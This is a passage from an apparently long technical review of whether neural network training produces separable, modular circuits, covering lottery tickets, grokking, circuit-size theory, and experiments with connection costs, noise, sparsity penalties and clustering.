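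Daniel Filan, another commenter, made an objection that applies to both the popular version and Wentworth's summary of it. The original experiments show that a pruned subnetwork can learn well when trained alone, but its weights may develop differently when the rest of the network is present, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training "finds" that subnetwork. Filan also pointed out that the original method failed on large networks. Pinson's work has since made the conjecture more plausible by showing how units that are well placed can outgrow the others during ordinary training, but only in very small networks.

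Abram Demski and a commenter called Vaniver thought Wentworth had set too high a standard, because a useful circuit need not begin as a single unit that detects dogs. Demski suggested a weighted combination of units could be enough, since gradient descent could find that easily. Vaniver thought each connection belongs to many good and bad subcircuits, and the gradient reflects its overall contribution to them. This seems closer to the results of the parity experiments, where a lucky unit has a head start but can't do the task yet.

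### What a ticket contains

A winning ticket is a subnetwork that learns a whole task. LeNet's ticket, for example, learns to recognize all ten digits. Pruning keeps the largest weights, whether or not they belong to an identifiable part, so the resulting network can be sparse without being modular. If we connect each of 1,000 units to ten others at random, only about 1% of the possible connections exist, but the units still don't form distinct clusters. We have to measure separately whether real pruned networks do.

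A ticket may not even be a fixed set of useful units. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained small networks to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups were on, a task that let them read off which groups each unit was detecting. One network was 97.8% accurate. When they kept only a quarter of its weights and reset them, its accuracy was 85.6% before any retraining and 96.3% afterwards.

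The retrained network often detected the same groups of inputs as before, but in different units. In one case, a unit would have had to detect four groups at once, and training moved one of the detectors to another unit. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of compatible starting points for the features rather than particular units. In their networks, a single unit can serve several features at once, so the mask and the list of surviving units don't show the boundaries between features.

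Pruning can still greatly reduce how much of a network someone would have to study. Frankle and colleagues pruned VGG-16, an image classifier with 14.7 million weights, to 1.5% of its original size without losing accuracy, once they had rewound it to an early training step. But that leaves about 220,000 weights, and pruning doesn't show how to divide them into parts that can be understood separately.

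## The preference for small circuits among solutions that fit

The search argument is about how hard a solution is to find. But many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and training may favour those that produce small circuits for reasons unrelated to search.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, ask how well a network handles new examples if it has the shortest description of all the networks that fit the training examples. They assume this network is already known and don't address how to find it. In one case, the examples come from a short program that checks whether a number up to N is prime. With about √N · ln N examples, the network's error rate on new numbers is at most about 1/√N. For numbers up to a million, ignoring constants, that means about 14,000 examples and an error rate of at most one in a thousand. The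 bound holds because few networks have short descriptions, so a wrong one is very unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck.

### Grokking on clock arithmetic

It is usually hard to tell whether a network contains a particular solution because that solution was easy to find or because training favoured it afterwards. In grokking, the two effects happen at different times. A network first gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right too after much more training.

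Clock arithmetic is the usual test. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, uses a clock with 97 numbers, which gives 9,409 possible sums, and trains its networks on 1,882 of them. When networks train on a larger share of the sums, they learn the general rule without the long delay.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers end up with. On a clock with p numbers, the network turns each number a into an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the angles of a and b using standard identities such as

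cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. On a clock with 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1, but at a frequency of 1 the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. At a frequency of 20 it scores 0.443. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

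Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The trigonometric circuit grows gradually during the second phase, while the network still fails on new sums, and the memorizing weights disappear during the third. Memorization probably comes first because memorizing any one training sum improves the fit by itself. Ease of search alone would therefore favour a table of special cases, so something else must explain why the network later replaces the table with the circuit.

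### Why the general circuit takes over

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. When two circuits fit the data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

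A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra example it has to store, whereas a general circuit already gets those examples right. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient. To test this, they trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay, as expected from the theory. In another experiment, they trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with partial accuracy, such as 83%, apparently because the two circuits were about equally efficient.

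These results are convincing because the theory predicted effects that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported before. They also show that weight decay favours whichever circuit needs less weight for the data at hand, even if that circuit isn't the general one. When there is little data, the table needs less weight.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since grokking also happens without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the size of the starting weights can also cause or prevent grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the learning rule as another way to select which solution a network reaches. So the preference for small circuits seems to depend partly on how engineers train the network.

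*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the general algorithm takes shape well before a network can use it. Networks trained on many wrong labels reached an accuracy of only 0.40%. When the researchers put the angles stored in those networks' weights into an idealized network, it scored 95.8%. Part of that accuracy came from the researchers' own knowledge, because the idealized network already had the right form for clock arithmetic. But the angles came from training, which supports the view that grokking strengthens an existing circuit instead of forming a new one.

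### A compact algorithm spread over many units

The trigonometric algorithm is compact because it needs only a few frequencies to compute every sum, but the circuit that implements it uses many units. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit of a two-layer network, and which one wins depends on each frequency's initial strength and alignment. Weight decay then removes what remains of the other frequencies.

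A clock with 31 numbers has only 15 different frequencies. If each unit in a layer of 256 settles on one frequency, at least 17 units on average share each frequency the network uses. These units respond to numbers across the whole clock, so removing one unit should weaken many answers slightly instead of disabling a particular job.

Weight decay may do little to concentrate such a circuit in fewer units. In a simple network with κ layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Suppose two identical copies of a circuit each supply half of the output. Each copy can then have smaller weights than a single full-strength circuit, and the total squared weight changes by a factor of

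2 · 2^(−2/κ) = 2^(1 − 2/κ)

With two layers, one circuit has the same weight penalty as two half-strength copies of it. With three layers, the two copies have a penalty 26% higher. A small total weight therefore doesn't imply a small number of units.

### The smallest circuit that fits the data

Counting logic gates is a stricter way to measure size. The minimum circuit size problem is to find the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that produces a given table of inputs and outputs. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, or about 4 × 10^61 for 20 gates.

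Trial and error long seemed to be the best method for compression problems like this one (Quanta Magazine, 2024). In *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems*, Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2024) present a faster method, which uses a circuit built in advance for inputs of a given length. If the shortest description has ℓ bits, trial and error takes about 2^ℓ steps, while their method takes about 2^(4ℓ/5). For 60 bits, that is about 4,000 times fewer steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with ℓ.

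Nobody has proved that the problem has no fast solution. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, but Jacot wrote in March 2026 that it was still unknown whether it is among the hardest problems in that class. Murray and Williams (2017) showed that a proof that it is would settle a major question about the limits of randomized algorithms, which helps explain why such a proof has been hard to find. Learning from examples corresponds to a version in which the table is incomplete. That version is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

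In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows as 2^(cn) for some constant c. Some earlier arguments that versions of the circuit-size problem are hard relied on this hypothesis. Those arguments no longer count as evidence, though their conclusions may still be true.

However, the new algorithm doesn't make small circuits easy to find. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, explains that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The usual translation of the circuit problem needs a variable for every gate on every example. A search for a 20-gate circuit that fits 1,000 examples would therefore have at least 20,000 variables,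 even though about 205 bits can specify any 20-gate circuit.

In November, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of a matrix requires arithmetic circuits larger than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem in NP has a fast solution. The result concerns how large a circuit for the permanent must be, and doesn't address how to find the smallest circuit for given data. P versus NP was still open in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

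### Jacot's bounds

Jacot argues that neural networks may nevertheless find circuits that are not too far from the smallest. Networks compute with real numbers, so Jacot considers how many gates it takes to approximate a function f to within an error ε. Write this number as C(f, ε), and suppose that

C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ)

Each time the permitted error halves, this limit grows by a factor of 2^γ. The factor is 8 when γ is 3 and 262,144 when γ is 18, which is roughly Jacot's value for large language models.

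The important threshold is γ = 2, which matches the scaling of Monte Carlo methods. These methods estimate an average from random samples and need four times as many samples to halve the error. Jacot calls the range above 2 "Harder than Monte Carlo".

Suppose f is the average of a thousand functions, each with its own circuit. A circuit for f can average over a random sample of these functions, using many rough approximations and only a few accurate ones. When γ is above 2, the accurate ones account for most of the gates, so the circuit for f needs only a constant factor more gates than the circuit for a single function, however many functions there are.

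The set of functions that circuits can approximate at this rate is convex, meaning that the average of any members is also a member. This is useful because a suitable search over a convex set can't get stuck at a poor solution just because it is better than its neighbours.

Gates are either present or absent, however, so a search can't adjust them gradually. Jacot therefore turns to residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. In simplified form, the complexity of such a network is

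R = Σ |w| · (how strongly the output depends on w)

This is a weighted L1 measure, so it adds up absolute sizes instead of squares. A network with a low R is easy to prune, since about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections (ignoring constants), however large the original network was.

Jacot proved a two-sided bound, using a more complicated version of R. A sufficiently smooth function with a small circuit has a residual network with low complexity, and a residual network with low complexity can be converted into a small circuit. Translating in both directions can square the number of gates in the worst case. So if 1,000 gates are enough, minimizing R guarantees only a circuit with at most about a million gates. The gap is much smaller for functions built from smooth steps.

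These bounds are theorems, but nobody has proved that gradient descent minimizes R. Ordinary weight decay penalizes a different quantity. Jacot expects the main difficulty to be proving that training escapes from saddle points, where the slope is zero but lower losses are nearby. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that learning arbitrary small circuits would break standard cryptographic assumptions, so no proof could cover every small circuit.

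Jacot's early investigations suggest that each escape from a saddle point adds roughly one sub-circuit. The time needed to learn a circuit would then grow exponentially with the size of its largest sub-circuit, not of the whole circuit. When steps in the computation feed into one another, learning them separately seems to require intermediate results that correlate with the final answer. The search argument depends on the same kind of partial credit, so a preference for small circuits doesn't remove the need for it.

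### How much of weight space a solution occupies

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers another reason to expect simple solutions. It measures how much of the space of possible weights gives nearly the same loss.

Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁², it is below 0.0001 whenever w₁ is within 0.01 of zero, which is true of 1% of all settings. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights have to be close to zero, and only about 0.008% of settings qualify. A solution that leaves more weights free takes up more space. More generally, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

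share of settings within ε of the lowest loss ≈ (a constant) · ε^λ

where λ, the learning coefficient, is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second.

A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits n examples, favours regions where this quantity is low:

n · (average loss) + λ · ln n

With a million examples, lowering a solution's λ by 10 favors it about as much as lowering its average loss by 0.00014. Simplicity therefore matters mainly when solutions fit almost equally well.

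Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point and doesn't sample the whole space, so these volumes are only a rough guide to what it finds. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite several studies in which networks with random weights tended to compute simple functions, and others in which networks trained by gradient descent showed a similar tendency. But a low λ doesn't require separate parts. If two parts share no weights and the loss is the sum of their losses, their coefficients add, so the separation brings no extra advantage.

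### Do general circuits grow out of special ones?

Quintin Pope, a writer on AI alignment, has suggested that gradient descent is biased toward general circuits. Under this hypothesis, training gradually combines shallow circuits, each of which handles some of the examples, into deeper circuits that handle more. Weight decay and noise from random batches would help by removing the shallow circuits.

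One critic compared this to cooling metal. A single large crystal would have less energy than many small grains, but most metals never form one because their atoms would first have to leave stable positions. Similarly, removing a shallow circuit that still produces correct answers could raise the loss before anything better replaced it.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that a network with many weights nearly always has some direction that leads downhill. If it already contained two methods of multiplication, A and B, its output could be

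a · A(x, y) + (1 − a) · B(x, y)

and training could move a smoothly from 1 to 0. The critic answered that this only prunes A from a network that already has both methods, and doesn't explain how A could turn into B. The critic also doubted that large numbers of weights guarantee a way down. A memory chip has millions of connections, but changing any single one makes it worse.

Grokking fits the critic's description better. The memorizing and general circuits exist side by side, and weight moves from one to the other. Both give the right answers on the training data, so no barrier separates them. This explains how a general circuit can replace the memorizing one once it exists, but doesn't show whether it developed from the shallow circuits.

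### Does small mean modular?

Sometimes the smallest circuit is clearly modular. Not counting NOT gates, a block of three gates can compute the parity of two bits. Every smallest circuit for the parity of n bits is a tree of n − 1 such blocks, with 3(n − 1) gates. For 16 bits, that is 15 blocks and 45 gates.

The blocks can pair up the bits in any order, so the smallest circuit for one large parity needn't contain any particular smaller parity. But suppose the circuit must also output the parities of four groups of four bits, as in the atomic tasks that Michaud and colleagues used. A tree that computes those four parities first can produce all five answers with the same 45 gates, while a tree that pairs up bits from different groups needs 36 more. Reuse makes the circuit smaller here because several tasks need the same intermediate result.

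Sharing results can also make a circuit less modular. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four numbers in the answer. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969. One of them is

(a₁₁ + a₂₂) · (b₁₁ + b₂₂)

which contributes to two of the four numbers. Five of the seven products serve two numbers each, so removing one of them usually damages two results instead of one. The savings grow when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists a long series of still faster methods. In this case, making the computation smaller means mixing together parts that the ordinary method keeps separate.

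Reuse is harder when the inputs differ. Suppose k tasks each need a calculation of s gates, and sending inputs to a shared circuit and getting results back takes r gates per task. Separate copies need k·s gates and a shared circuit needs s + k·r, so sharing saves gates only if

s > r · k / (k − 1)

If two tasks use the same 100-gate calculation and routing takes 10 gates per task, sharing one circuit reduces the total from 200 gates to 120. If the calculation takes only 5 gates, sharing increases the total from 10 to 25. Sharing also requires a circuit that can run more than once. An ordinary feedforward network passes each input through its layers only once, so it needs two adders to add two different pairs of numbers in the same layer.

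How size is measured also matters. Chatterjee and Sudijono's measure counts a repeated stretch of weights as one copy plus the number of repetitions. A loop that repeats a 20-gate calculation 50 times takes 1,000 gates when laid out as a circuit, but its description is hardly longer than that of a single copy. A network with a short description can therefore contain many copies of the same part, and someone who recognized the copies would need to work out that part only once.

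## Other pressures that make networks modular

For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to produce modular networks by adding some pressure toward modularity, first in simulated evolution and later in gradient descent. Most of their experiments include control networks, which learn the same task through the same search but without that pressure. The controls are as informative as the modular networks because they test whether the search alone produces modularity.

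### Goals that change but share subgoals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to produce logic circuits in one experiment and tiny neural networks in another. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates, keeps the ones that perform best, and repeats this for many generations. The neural networks received a grid of eight pixels, four wide and two high, and had to recognize certain patterns in the left half and others in the right half.

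When the goal was always to report whether both halves of the grid contained a pattern, the evolved networks were not modular. Switching the goal every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right" produced networks with one module for each half, plus a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch.

Kashtan and Alon scored structural modularity with Q, the measure that Béna and Goodman later used. For a given division of the units into groups, it is

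Q = Σ (over groups) [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's units. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected there if the wiring were random. Q is 0.45 for two groups with ten connections inside each and one between them, and 0.17 for two groups with seven inside each and seven between them. Researchers usually look for the division with the highest Q and compare that Q with the scores of randomly wired networks. Q depends only on the wiring, so it doesn't reflect, for example, whether two connections always cancel out.

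Changing goals can also make evolution faster. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted how many generations a random population needed to achieve a goal. In some cases, changing the goal along the way reduced this number dramatically, and the effect was largest when the goals shared subgoals. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) suggested a mechanism for this speed-up in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) found in simulations that logic circuits and RNA structures evolved under changing goals adapted quickly to new combinations of the same subgoals.

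This effect comes from the cost of searching. Suppose a network has 40 on/off settings, four of which belong to the final part. After a switch, evolution needs to search only the 16 combinations of those four settings if the network is modular. In a non-modular network where 20 settings had to change together, there would be about a million combinations to search. Networks that reach the next solution sooner leave more descendants, so modular designs spread.

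But the saving comes from adapting repeatedly to changing goals, so a network trained on one fixed goal doesn't benefit from it. In ordinary training, random batches change the examples at every step but not how the subgoals combine, so they could create at most a weak version of this pressure.

The effect on modularity is also fragile. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), it appears only when goals change at certain rates, and it can fail to appear in other types of network. A small group of AI safety researchers tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment in 2022 and got non-modular networks whether the goals were fixed or alternating. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't change this. They chose parents by a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon had used and didn't attempt the logic circuits, so the replication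 wasn't exact, but a general effect should still appear despite such differences.

The group's own explanation is that a modular network adapts well to many different changes, but some non-modular network may need an even smaller adjustment for one particular switch. If the same two goals alternate hundreds of times, evolution can find that network and fine-tune it. The group proposed drawing goals from a large set with the same subtasks and never repeating one, which would leave nothing to fine-tune. They also admitted that their algorithm might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

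### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. They used a similar eight-pixel task. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes this task as separable because a network can process each side before combining the answers. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. When selection also favoured fewer connections, the networks were significantly more modular and adapted faster.

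Penalizing connections has this effect here because separating the two sides halves their number. If eight pixels all connect to eight units, there are 64 connections. If the four pixels on each side connect only to four units on that side, there are 32. The task can be split this way, so the network with fewer connections can still solve it. On other tasks, the network with the fewest connections may be tangled, as Strassen's method for multiplying matrices suggests.

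A connection cost would still affect which network a learner chose even if the learner had unlimited computing time to compare every possible network, so it isn't a search cost.

A connection cost also affects how modules fit together. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) evolved networks on hierarchical tasks, where small subproblems combine into larger ones. The networks became hierarchical only with a connection cost, which also made them modular. So a learner can solve a hierarchical task with a network that isn't hierarchical.

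Connection costs work with gradient descent too. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, trained a recurrent network on 20 simple tasks, modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys, that share many subtasks. They placed its 400 hidden units on a square grid and added a penalty to the loss:

λ · [ Σ |w| + A · Σ (distance between the two units × |w|) ]

The first sum covers all the weights and biases, and the second covers the connections between hidden units and penalizes longer ones more. The method also swapped the positions of units when that shortened the wiring. After training, about 100 units still mattered, and units with similar functions sat next to each other. Liu and colleagues compared the layout with 10,000 random shuffles of the same units. Networks trained with no penalty, or with a penalty that ignored distance, were no more clustered than the shuffles.

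However, the units in a fully connected layer have no natural positions. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Functional groups could therefore exist in all these networks but look scattered in some.

### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested gradient descent on about the most modular task possible. The network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different random function of only one input, so the ideal network would consist of four separate channels.

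Qian and colleagues counted the channels by comparing the incoming weights of the units in each layer. Units that use the same inputs form a group, and a standard calculation gives one value near zero for each separate group. A network with four channels should therefore have four values near zero, then a clear jump to the fifth. Networks trained without noise did not show this pattern, even though they had learned a task with four independent parts.

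The reason is that mixed solutions are so common. Suppose two units have to carry two signals, u and v. They can carry one signal each, or they can carry

(u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2

and the next layer can recover u and v by adding and subtracting in the same way. Countless other blends would work equally well. Qian and colleagues describe modular solutions as a vanishingly small part of the space of all solutions. A learner that settles for the first solution it reaches will therefore probably end up with a mixed one. This is nearly the reverse of the search argument, because here the tangled solutions are the easy ones to find.

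Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the activity of each unit during training. If h is a unit's activity, the variance of the noise was proportional to |h|^α. With one hidden layer, the noise increases the average error by

σ² · Σ w² · |h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise and each w is a weight leading out of a unit with activity h. When α = 0, the noise is equally strong in every unit, and the expression reduces to an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Mixing then costs nothing extra. In the example with two units, the squared outgoing weights add up to 2 whether or not the signals are mixed.

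The networks became modular when α was 1 or 2, which made more active units noisier. To see how this can happen, suppose α is 1, u is 1 and v is 0. With separate signals, the two units have activities of 1 and 0, which sum to 1. With mixed signals, both units have an activity of 0.71, and the sum is 1.41. If u and v are both 1, mixing gives the smaller sum, so in this simple case the result depends on the data. Qian and colleagues got modules in a linear network with this kind of noise when only one input was active at a time. In networks with nonlinear units, modules also appeared when all the inputs were active.

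A penalty with the same form as the noise term also made networks modular without any noise. When the task required two of the inputs to be mixed first, the penalised network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that, and when the mixing had to come last, it happened in the last layer. The penalty can therefore lead a network to the right modules even when the inputs aren't already divided that way.

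Two of the other pressures tested, weight decay and dropout, are common in ordinary training. Weight decay produced no modules. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, did produce modules at a dropout rate of 5%, because switching off a more active unit causes a larger disturbance. Modules in a network trained with dropout are therefore not necessarily due to search cost.

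### Discovering the parts takes data

Even with the right penalty, the modules appeared only when there was enough training data. Qian and colleagues varied the number of independent functions, D, and found that the number of examples needed grew exponentially with D. Their explanation is that the network has to discover which inputs each output ignores. It can do so by comparing examples that lie close together, but nearby examples become rare as the number of inputs grows. They estimate the requirement as roughly

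β · D · (range of each input / size of a small neighbourhood)^D

where β is a factor greater than 1 that allows for error. If the range is five neighbourhoods wide, this comes to 2,500β examples for four functions and about 3.1 million β for eight. A learner that already knew which input went with which output would need no more examples for eight functions than for one, because every example contains information about all of them.

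The amount of searching needed to find the divisions between parts can itself grow exponentially, and the simple calculations for the second step of the search argument leave this out.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by building the modules in from the start. They considered tasks in which the answer is a sum of k functions:

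y(x) = (1/√k) · Σ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)

Each Uⱼ picks out a few directions in the input x, and the function yⱼ depends only on those. Under a simplified theory that treats a network's output as linear in its weights, an ordinary network, which treats the input as a whole, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a network made of modules that each receive only a few directions, the number of examples needed can be bounded independently of the full input's dimension.

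Ordinary training often failed to achieve that enormous potential saving. On a task made of sine waves along hidden directions, a modular network with random starting weights did worse than an ordinary network. The modular network had the right kind of structure, but training still had to find the right directions for its modules.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore chose the starting directions by a special method. If a module looks along the wrong directions, it probably needs larger weights to fit the data. The method adjusts the directions to minimise

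yᵀK⁻¹y

where y is the list of training answers and K is a table of how similar each pair of training inputs looks along the candidate directions. The result is the smallest total squared weight that can fit the answers. They repeated this from a new random start for each module, then trained the whole network with gradient descent. Modular networks prepared in this way needed less data than both alternatives, and their starting directions clustered closely around the true ones.

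Modular networks can keep some of their advantage even with random starting weights. On a nonlinear version of the task with five inputs and five modules, the ordinary network had an average test loss of 1.30, compared with 0.56 for the modular network with random starting weights and 0.39 for the one with specially prepared weights. Boopathy and colleagues also say that their method did not remove the effect of input dimension in practice, because modular networks with many inputs are still difficult to train. So although a modular solution would need much less data, that is weak evidence that gradient descent finds it.

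### Sparsity penalties in networks with several tasks

The tasks in these last two studies have parts that don't need one another. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, studied arithmetic tasks that overlap, which gives a network a reason to share some of its work. The network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to produce five results at once:

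- a + b
- ab
- a²
- b²
- a(a + b)

The network had three hidden layers of 300 units and a separate block of outputs for each task. In the main experiments, the penalty was the sum of the weights' absolute values. This kind of penalty tends to push unneeded weights to exactly zero.

Shi and colleagues measured functional modularity, not wiring. They silenced each weight in turn and recorded how much each of the five results changed. Suppose a share p₁ of a weight's total importance belongs to the first task, p₂ to the second, and so on. Its specialisation score is

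(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one task, 0.375 if it matters equally for only two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. The score for a block of weights is the average over its important weights, with more influential ones counting more.

The median score in the deepest of the three blocks was 0.28 over 30 runs without a penalty, and 0.88 with a strong one. The first block stayed much less specialised even with the strong penalty, so the early layers still served several tasks. A penalty on squared weights was much less effective than one on their absolute sizes, as one might expect from Qian and colleagues' result for weight decay.

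The two studies partly disagree. When Qian and colleagues penalised the absolute sizes of the weights in a simple linear network, they got sparse connections but no modules. They were looking for separate channels in the wiring, whereas Shi and colleagues measured which weights mattered for which task. A network can score well on Shi and colleagues' measure without having separate channels.

Shi and colleagues also extracted the weights that mattered most for each task and tried to combine them as parts. In one test, they fed a and b to the addition part, then gave its answer and a to the multiplication part, which produced a(a + b). In another, they computed a² and ab separately and added the results. With strong penalties, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that task without retraining.

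This is good evidence that the parts are useful outside the computation in which they developed. But the researchers chose how to connect them and converted each intermediate answer into clean bits before passing it on. The original network had learned a(a + b) as a separate task, and the test doesn't show that it used its addition circuit for that task.

### Would search cost be enough?

If search cost alone made networks modular, the controls in these experiments should have been modular. They faced the same search as the other networks, and in several cases the task was ideal for learning in parts. In Qian and colleagues' task, for example, each output contributes separately to the loss, so the network gets partial credit for every function it learns. Yet the network trained without noise learned all four functions and mixed their signals. Shi and colleagues' unpenalised networks scored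 low on specialisation, and Clune and colleagues got non-modular networks when they selected for performance alone.

This is strong evidence that search cost isn't sufficient to produce modules that these measures can detect, though it may still contribute. The tasks were small, and the networks could learn them without much difficulty, so a task that is infeasible to learn in one piece would be a fairer test. The composite parities that Michaud and colleagues studied came close to that, and there too the parts became clearly separable only after training with a group penalty.

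Another possible explanation for the results is that the unpenalised networks already contained parts, and the penalty only made them easier to see. Some of the evidence fits this. Shi and colleagues could also recombine parts from networks trained without a penalty, though those parts were larger and more diffuse. In Liu and colleagues' method, swapping the positions of units changes only the layout. If ordinary networks already contain parts, better interpretability tools might find them. Otherwise, engineers would have to train networks differently, as OpenAI did with language models in which most weights are zero.

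Other evidence suggests that the pressures change the computation itself. Qian and colleagues sorted the units of every network into the best groups they could find before looking for channels, so the original order of the units can't explain why the noise-free networks had no channels. Clune and colleagues' modular networks also adapted faster to new environments, which a difference in appearance alone wouldn't explain. But evolution changes individual connections, so even the same parts might be easier to adapt when they line up with individual units.

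In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) show how much the answer can depend on the test. They trained image classifiers on 100 kinds of object and divided a layer of 512 units into four modules. For each image, only the most active module stayed on. An extra loss term, which didn't use the images' labels, encouraged the network to choose clearly among the modules for each image and to use all four about equally.

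They then measured how much information the identity of the most active module gives about the kind of object in the image. With four modules, the maximum is about 1.39. Ordinary networks, divided into four blocks for comparison, scored 0.04, so they had almost no specialisation by this measure. Networks with competing modules scored 0.65 but were about one percentage point less accurate.

Ablation gave a less clear result. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each kind of object to the module that responded to it most often, removed one module at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

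| Network and layer | Loss on the module's own objects | Loss on other objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Competing modules, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, the difference was almost the same for both kinds of network. This could mean that the ordinary network contained some specialised parts that the first measure missed. But removing one of its blocks also lowered its score on the other objects by more than 20 points, so the blocks were far from independent.

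Another of their controls used the same competition term but kept all four modules on during training. The most active module still revealed a lot about the object, but individual modules did not work reliably when Rossigneux and Haroun switched the others off. A module can therefore be easy to recognize and still depend on the rest of the network.

A fair test of the two readings would start with a network trained without a penalty. Researchers would look for parts in combinations of units as well as in individual units, then remove each one. If removing a part disabled one task and left the others intact, about as cleanly as in a penalised network, that would show that the parts form without the penalty. The same method would also have to find no parts in networks with random weights, because a flexible enough search can find apparent parts in almost any network.

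They could then switch on the penalty and continue training on all the tasks. If the penalty only reveals existing parts, the parts they had already found should remain and become concentrated in fewer weights. If it creates the parts, removing the original candidates should damage many tasks at first, and fewer only as training continues. Every task must stay in the training data, because otherwise the penalty can make one part look separate by erasing the others.

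## Tests for separate parts in ordinary trained networks

Researchers have used three main methods to look for separate parts in networks that nobody trained to be modular. They group strongly connected units, search for the weights that a particular task needs, or remove one half of a two-part rule to see whether the other half still works. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current language models, so it is early evidence about step 4 of the search argument, the claim that the parts remain visible after training.

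### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph, in which units are points and connections are lines. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight. They divided each graph into 12 groups and scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ (over groups) [ strength of connections leaving the group / strength of all connection ends in the group ]

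Dividing the n-cut by 12, the number of groups, gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a group. A connection inside a group counts twice in the denominator of this share because both its ends are in the group. If a group has ten connections inside it and five leaving it, all equally strong, its share is 5/25, or 0.2.

Finding the best division is NP-hard, so they used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix

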